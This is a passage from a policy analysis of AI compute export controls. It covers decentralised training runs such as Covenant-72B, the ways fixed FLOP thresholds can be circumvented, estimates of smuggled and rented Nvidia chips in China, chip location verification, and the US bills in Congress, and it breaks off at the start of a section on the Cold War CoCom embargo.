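Judged by peak speed alone, gaming cards are much cheaper than data-center chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second and cost $1,599 at its US launch, whereas an H100 has typically cost $25,000 or more. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 60,000 RTX 4090s, which would cost $96 million at the launch price instead of at least $250 million.

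But the gaming cards would draw nearly four times as much electricity as the H100s, about 27 megawatts compared with 7, and would spend much more of their time waiting for data. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.15 terabytes before counting any intermediate results. That fills 15 H100s or 48 gaming cards. Splitting a model across more chips means moving more data between them, and a gaming card's connection to its neighbours is about 14 times slower than an H100's.

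Nvidia also reserves direct transfers between chips in different machines for its data-centre products. Data from gaming cards has to pass through each machine's main processor. Gupta and colleagues note that this limit is in Nvidia's driver software, not the silicon, so it isn't a dependable barrier. They also cite reports that Chinese companies use gaming cards for AI. The cards are much better suited to small models and to running already trained models than to large training runs. The RTX 4090 exceeded the limit set in the 2023 rule, and Nvidia made another reduced version, the 4090D, for China.

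Ordinary processors, or CPUs, are weaker still for training. Intel has added matrix units to its Xeon server processors, and a 64-core fifth-generation Xeon has a theoretical peak of about 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a fifth of an H100's. It costs more than twice as much per operation as an H100, and its memory is roughly nine times slower.

Even so, CSET found that some CPUs now exceed the control threshold. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full export licence for China, and 13 of Intel's Xeons fell into a category with a faster procedure. The American government probably didn't intend this, since its list of covered chip types leaves out general-purpose processors. CSET expects more CPUs to exceed the threshold as they improve.

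To CSET's knowledge, companies use CPUs mainly for running models and not for training them. They could still help a developer to train indirectly. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for serving users, and each AI chip that a CPU replaces in that work becomes available for training. Controlling CPUs would close this route, but at a price. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023, and Chinese customers who feared losing access would have more reason to buy Chinese processors. (American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters.)

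### Training across distant sites

Fast chips may also be spread across distant sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training on them. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, independent contributors pool their hardware, ideally with nobody in charge.

The difficulty in both cases is communication. DeepSeek-V3 updated its weights about 235,000 times, about once every 20 seconds, and in ordinary training every copy of the model has to exchange a full set of corrections at each update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model that size would take 8 days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

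Researchers at Google DeepMind published the basic solution, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the data. It then sends the other sites the change in its weights. All sites apply the average of these changes and start the next round from the same point. The researchers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

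Sites can also compress what they send. The largest open run so far, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The saving is easy to calculate:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Since the sites also skipped 29 of every 30 exchanges, each sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training with uncompressed 32-bit numbers. Each site added most of the value of the numbers it left out to the numbers it chose from in the next round.

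Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of what each has learnt. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, 10,000 sites would need six times the FLOP of a single cluster to train an equally good model.

### What the open runs have achieved

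INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. Each site trained on its own for about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates with the others. Nous Research followed with Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Covenant-72B came out in March 2026.

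Lidin and colleagues tested all three models and two others of similar size, trained on ordinary clusters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The FLOP figures here are estimates from the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Scattered | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
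| Consilience | Scattered | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Scattered | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is the first of these models to match ordinary ones of its size. It did worse than both models it was compared with on four of the other six tests, which mostly cover common sense and basic science. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models were trained on different data and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. Still, the results make it hard to argue that scattered training ruins a model.

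Covenant-72B's training run also used chips that were scattered but powerful. Anyone could join without permission, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which are more than twice as fast as the H100. A group of people with gaming cards could not have taken part, since every site had to hold a complete copy of the model. Other methods split one model across many home computers, and the company Pluralis has used a volunteer network to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model, about a tenth of Covenant-72B's size.

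Decentralised training runs are far smaller than those at the frontier. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth of the computation behind xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, which was then still in training, used a twentieth of the computation set as the EU's threshold and one two-hundredth of California's.

Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, released 16 months earlier, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year.

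Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, though it doesn't expect the technology to be the main limit. In one precedent, Folding@home, volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. Epoch AI calculates that a network running at Folding@home's peak speed could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That figure is probably too high for AI training, since Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation uses hardware very differently. The Bitcoin network is a more encouraging precedent. Its participants have invested about $30 billion in equipment, and the same sum would buy an AI data centre big enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

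Large companies can link distant sites much more easily because they can pay for dedicated fibre. They would do this to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. Each of the dozen sites would still use nearly as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, so spreading the run out this way would not hide it.

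### Rules that depend on seeing large clusters

Scattering chips doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, and usually increases it. A country that can't buy enough chips for one big cluster therefore can't buy enough for a hundred small ones, which is why Kryś and colleagues think export controls will stay relevant.

Rules that depend on detecting large clusters are more vulnerable to scattered training. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on a cluster only if its chips had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B's participants used ordinary internet connections, so even a very large network like theirs would not have counted as a cluster under such a definition. Ansari calls the assumption that frontier training happens in a few identifiable buildings "increasingly fragile" and warns that large training runs could become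 physically undetectable within a decade. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that rules based on cluster size need other safeguards alongside them.

Thresholds on a model's total computation still apply when a developer spreads training across many sites, but they are harder to enforce. Kryś and colleagues borrow the term "structuring" from finance, where it means dividing a large payment into smaller ones that banks don't have to report. A developer could similarly divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. Ansari notes that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power and network use with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but less accurately when the work is spread over several providers. Cloud companies could address this by checking who their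 customers are and sharing records of how many chip-hours each one uses, but progress has been slow.

A government might also want to stop a dangerous model's training, or shut the model down afterwards. Kryś and colleagues worry that a network with no central coordinator would have no off switch, although no project had reached that point when they wrote. Covenant-72B hadn't either, because its participants exchanged updates through the storage service of one American company, Cloudflare, and a validator decided which updates counted in each round. A court order to Cloudflare or the validator could presumably have interrupted the run.

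How serious this is depends on the compute limit a rule sets. Volunteers have already trained a model with more than 10^23 FLOP, so a treaty with a limit that low could not rely on monitoring large data centres. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is still 20 times the compute of the largest open run. To exceed a limit of 10^26 or more, a secret project would need so many chips that buying them would probably expose it.

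### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

A threshold fixed in law also becomes less effective each year, wherever the chips are, because developers need less and less computation to reach a given level of ability.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, is a good example. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. According to a July 2026 report by the technology site Tom's Hardware, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but said it beat every other model in the company's tests, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

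Moonshot has not disclosed how much text K3 was trained on. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion tokens, the figure for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, and estimate about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. (The simple rule of thumb gives 2.2 × 10^25.) K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. So even if the 35 trillion figure is well off, K3, a model just behind the leaders, almost certainly stayed under that threshold, though it exceeded the EU's.

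Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, meaning that the same computation produced more improvement. It credits better data, a sparser mixture of experts, and two changes to the model's structure. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that one change reduces the computation that attention needs on long texts, and the other lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. If the 2.5-fold figure is right, K2's methods would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to produce a model as good as K3. If efficiency kept improving 2.5-fold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 10^25 in two and a half years.

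Some of that saving may not be Moonshot's own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the company of using 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to train its models. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, gives the new model some of the benefit of the computation used to train the other one, but the new model's FLOP count doesn't include that computation. Ansari describes how a developer could exploit this by training a large model above a threshold, never releasing it, and distilling it into a smaller model below the threshold. Letting a finished model reason for longer also improves its answers without adding any training computation.

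Legislators can change the threshold, but they face pressure both to raise it and to lower it. Frontier developers use far more computation every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and some researchers have recommended raising the EU's to 10^26 FLOP. That would spare many developers the paperwork, but it would also exempt models like K3. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would eventually bring in university laboratories and small companies. The EU's law allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for them, and Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to test what models can do as well as count FLOP.

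## How much restricted computing power has China obtained anyway?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies were renting about a million more in data centres abroad. Either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If both are about right, China got more computing power from smuggled and rented chips than from its own chipmakers and legal imports combined.

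These chips also avoid most of the problems developers have with substitutes. A smuggled H100 runs the CUDA software developers already have, and a rented cluster usually comes with fast links and someone to repair it.

### Counting smuggled chips from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for the computing power smuggled into China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's. They would equip about 33 clusters like the one Meituan used for LongCat-2.0, which had a combined speed of about 20,000 H100e.

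Nobody keeps a record of smuggled goods, so Epoch AI built two models to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China, one based on diversion from the lawful supply chain and the other on resale in China. The two estimates should be about equal, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then reach a user in China, usually through a reseller. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which pick a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculate the total, and repeat this many times to show how widely the totals vary.

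The diversion model starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. It lowers this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for shipments that nobody noticed. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

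The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers look for customers openly and reporters can find them. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and The New York Times nearly 100. The model assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For part of 2025 it allows for much larger sellers, because the Financial Times had described one that sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months. It also adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

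Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median was 660,000, which is closer to the other model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because both models produce a few very high totals and averaging such totals pushes the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is only justified if the two models' errors are independent. Both rely heavily on the same few newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

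### The effect of undetected shipments

The least certain input is the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that investigators or journalists have found. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Drug smuggling would suggest a lower rate, but chip smuggling leaves invoices, and investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments.

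A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that three-quarters of the largest alleged diversion reached China, half of the second largest, and all of the others. Epoch AI's general discount for inaccurate reporting, about 20%, then leaves roughly 150,000 H100e of credible allegations. The total is:

smuggled H100e = credible allegations ÷ detection rate

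At a detection rate of 25%, this gives 600,000. At 10% it gives 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000. These results cover nearly the whole range of the diversion model, so most of that range's width comes from not knowing the detection rate. More indictments alone won't reveal the rate, because they could mean either that smuggling has grown or that investigators have got better at finding it.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025 in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

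| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Both years, H100e | 90% interval for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Based on CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are closer when counted in chips, at 378,000 for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining difference comes from which chips each group thinks people smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk assumes more H100s.

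The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers from CNAS too. All three are also sensitive to single news stories. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents when prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

### Super Micro, Megaspeed and the smaller cases

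Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The table shows these two cases and two smaller ones.

| Company | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100e | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | 141,000 | $2.5 billion | Criminal charges, not yet proven |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | $1.7 billion | Under investigation; the company denies smuggling |
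| Aperia | About 10,000 | 10,000 | $250 million | Its chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | – | Plea deal |

Super Micro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged several people connected with it, including a co-founder. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary company and most of them then went on to China. But the only specific figure they give in the indictment for servers reaching China is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

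Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that the servers went to a firm in Bangkok called OBON. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to see where in Thailand OBON could have used the servers.

The Megaspeed case is less clear. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't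 published a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation from the Commerce Department.

If Nvidia is right that Megaspeed's chips are all accounted for, about 40% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list should be removed. The rough calculation above would then give about 440,000 H100e instead of 600,000. The estimate falls by less than 40% because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that few or none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

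Newer reports could raise the estimate. Grunewald cites an account in The Information, based on two people, that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips, and the account was not on Epoch AI's list. But the 240,000 may include some chips that Megaspeed bought, and nobody has tested the account in court.

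Few of the alleged quantities have been tested in court. But Hao Global's case ended in a plea deal, according to which the 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. Those chips are less than 1% of the total on Epoch AI's list. Aperia, another Singapore company, was one of the first firms in Southeast Asia that Nvidia named as an official cloud partner.

According to Chinese financing documents, a drone distributor has been renting banned Nvidia servers to Moonshot AI inside China. The distributor had acquired the servers from a firm owned by an internet liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than its business seemed to need.

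Nvidia said for years that it had seen no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports the company's position that it did not knowingly sell to any firm that diverted chips to China. Even if that is true, it doesn't lower the estimates, because the diversion happens after Nvidia's sale.

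### Why smuggling grew in 2025

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024. Faster chips explain part of the increase, since the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds. The controls probably explain some of the rest. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 until April 2025, and by then had bought about $18 billion worth, or roughly 220,000 H100e. The United States then required a licence for it, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips entered China over about the next three months. Dealers described the B200 as the most sought-after chip and the easiest to find, even though it had never been legal to sell in China.

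So smuggled chips, which were better than the H20, replaced part of the computing power that China lost to the H20 restriction. The US government promised that summer to allow H20 sales again, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the black market recovered. The recent prosecutions may also have reduced smuggling.

### Renting chips in other countries

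A Chinese company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Until last month's rule, renting was generally legal because it didn't count as an export. According to Grunewald, the main condition was that neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company could be headquartered in China.

Megaspeed's main declared business was of this kind. It put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. A rule based on where a company is headquartered doesn't deal well with arrangements like this, where the customer may have nearly as much control as an owner.

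ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to computing power abroad equivalent to about 1.03 million H100 chips. It added up plausible sizes for known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered sites. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The others include sites that Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, and sites in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia that appear in tender documents or press reports. American cloud companies declined to say how much of their computing serves customers based in China.

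The same article adds up all of China's computing power.

| Source | H100e | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

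A colleague at ChinaTalk worked independently from demand, estimating how much computing China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. With uncertainties this large, some of that agreement must be luck, but it makes a tenfold error much less likely.

The row for Chinese-designed chips overstates the capability of China's own industry, because more than three-quarters of it is Huawei's, and Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on Korean memory. Nearly half of the row for legal imports comes from about 1.5 million H20s. They count for only 224,000 H100e, which greatly understates how useful they are for running finished models.

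In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and rented chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. The share was 52% by ChinaTalk's figures, or 55% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. Those figures mostly describe the end of 2025, and Huawei has made many chips since then, so a slightly lower share a year later is plausible.

### What rented chips can do

The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects it does. During training, the chips exchange data with each other thousands of times an hour, but they are all in or near the same building. The developer in Beijing sends the training data once and then mostly watches the results, so a delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article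 thought China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. Those restrictions would matter for some kinds of training, but hardly for a run on public text.

Rented clusters may be better suited to training than smuggled chips, which often arrive in small lots. One broker on Epoch AI's list handled 2,400 chips and another 4,800, and many sellers have only a few dozen a month. Nvidia won't service a cluster built from smuggled chips, and nobody outside China knows how well local engineers can repair one. A cloud company in Malaysia can openly buy tens of thousands of the newest chips, connect them properly and call Nvidia for repairs.

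But access to rented chips can end quickly, because foreign data centre owners must obey American rules to keep buying American chips. By contrast, Washington can do very little about a smuggled chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. Last month's rule lets a data centre provide only about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, so the companies would have to spread their million H100e over some 1,350 data centres to avoid licensing.

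In mid-November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict it. It is too early to know how strictly the Bureau will enforce the new rule or how many licences it will grant.

### The small flow of licensed H200s

Since December 2025 the US government has also been willing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland, less than a third of the number of chips that Megaspeed alone bought. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these H200s amount to about 40,000 H100e, or 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

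This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, which would be 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Perhaps many of them were among those reportedly stuck in Hong Kong without Chinese approval. In any case, Nvidia has stopped these shipments, and Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

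American policymakers argued for much of 2026 over whether to sell China the H200, but China has so far obtained far less computing power through licensed purchases than through smuggling or renting. Licensed purchases could have added much more if Beijing had let its companies buy freely, since 600,000 H200s would nearly equal everything Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in over two years.

### Leakage or defeat?

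Many people in Washington now think that the controls often fail to keep computing power from China. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that companies evade or violate them through smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The estimates support this view. Chinese developers have used large quantities of restricted chips, including many that are a generation newer than anything they could legally buy. The median estimate of smuggled chips is more than 20 times the 29,000 H100s that a developer would need, at 40% utilisation, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

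Defenders of the controls can point to the same estimates. ChinaTalk puts the world's total at about 20 million H100e. China had about 14% of that with all smuggled and rented chips included, which was still far below America's share. Without those chips it would have had 7%.

Smuggled chips also cost more. Epoch AI estimates that they sell on the Chinese black market for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. In one case, chips that had cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. The chips in the two largest cases cost about $17,000 per H100e before any markup. At that price, 660,000 H100e would cost $11 billion, and Chinese buyers would have paid another $5–11 billion in markup. ByteDance or Alibaba can afford such a large markup, but it hurts start-ups and universities much more.

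The controls have kept China as a whole short of computing power, which limits how many experiments its developers can run and how many users they can serve. But they have not put any particular level of training out of reach for a large Chinese company that is willing to pay, particularly one that rents. If the aim is to keep China's AI industry behind America's, evasion has so far seriously weakened the controls but not defeated them. The controls have almost certainly failed if the aim is to stop China's armed forces from getting a few thousand good chips, because many of the known smuggling cases were that large.

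The upper end of the estimates would weaken the case for export controls. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million H100e, those chips provided most of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025, and China had close to 20% of the world total.

### Checking where chips are

Nobody noticed for a long time that Megaspeed's chips might be missing, and a year after Nvidia's audit the two sides still disagree about whether they were. Regular location checks would settle such disputes much sooner. The Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the advanced AI chips they send overseas or keep checking their stocks.

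A common proposal for tracking uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and it has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets the right answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The nearest large Chinese city is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. A congested network can make a chip look further away than it is, so an honest owner might fail the test. But a chip in Beijing can't answer in time unless someone has copied its key. The method needs more servers in places such as northern Vietnam, where the Chinese border is close.

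Nvidia has started to do this. According to Faisal, the company announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The value of those audits would depend largely on whether auditors can trust the software's reports when a customer has a reason to falsify them.

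Even a perfect location check would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, most of which will be useful for several more years. It also would not show who is using a chip, so a Malaysian cluster that works entirely for a Chinese customer would pass. ChinaTalk therefore argues for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The Biden administration proposed such a rule in January 2024 but never put it into force. Without one, the government can't tell how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and a limit like the one in the November rule is hard to enforce.

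### The bills in Congress

Reuters lists four bills that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass in November 2026. Besides the Chip Security Act, they are:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips.
- The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.
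- The MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

The AI Overwatch Act is the broadest of them. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, as Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported. By December, the proposed ban had been cut to 18 months. Faisal adds that the bill would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips and now has its own provisions on remote access.

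The ban would change little in the short run, because the administration already refuses to allow Blackwell sales to China. The Act would mainly prevent it from changing its mind, as it did over the H20 and H200. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) notes that the Act also rules out blanket approvals for exports to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The provisions on remote access could matter more, because the November rule is only a regulation, which a later administration could withdraw as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

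Congressional leaders planned to attach three of the bills (AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH) to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal. By then, negotiators had softened the MATCH Act. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work outright. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Beijing had already objected in July, when the three measures first entered the defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the technological rivalry.

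None of this was law in early December 2026. In October 2025 the Senate easily passed a defence bill containing an earlier measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The final bill left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. Since then, Huang's difficulties have made it awkward for anyone to side with Nvidia. Even so, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65%, and expected President Trump to demand concessions in return.

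## What did the Cold War embargo on computers and machine tools achieve?

The bills before Congress have a precedent in the Cold War embargo. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, which responded by smuggling it, copying it and buying it through third countries. The Soviet Union got Western machines in large numbers, but in 1990 it was still at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies. It is harder to say how much of that gap the embargo caused, because Soviet industry was bad at using new technology wherever it came from.

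### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they founded in Paris in 1949 without a treaty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes CoCom as a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, eventually, Australia.

The embargo followed from NATO's military strategy, as Wallerstein and Snyder explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). The alliance could not match the Warsaw Pact in troop numbers, so it relied on better weapons and had to keep the technology in them from the Pact. Washington also pressured its allies through the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end American aid to any country that would not help control strategic exports.

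CoCom had separate lists for arms, nuclear goods and "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Computers and machine tools were on the dual-use list. Each government issued its own licences and could approve sales of the least sensitive items by itself. The committee looked favourably on requests to sell some others. For everything else, the government had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could block.

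A single objection could also keep an item on the list. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 report by the US National Academies, argues that this weakened the embargo because members claimed to support controls they no longer believed in and then enforced them laxly. The lists also went out of date, because a full review took four years. If computer speeds double every two years, a limit set at half the speed of the best machines falls to an eighth of the best speed by the next review. Members argued for ten years over which computers to restrict, and settled it in the mid-1980s by removing the less powerful ones from the list.

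The United States usually wanted the strictest lists but also submitted most of the requests for exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union. The National Academies considered countries outside CoCom the weakest point in the system. Many of them did not stop buyers from re-exporting Western goods, and some, such as Singapore, India and Brazil, were starting to make advanced products themselves.

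### Copying the IBM System/360

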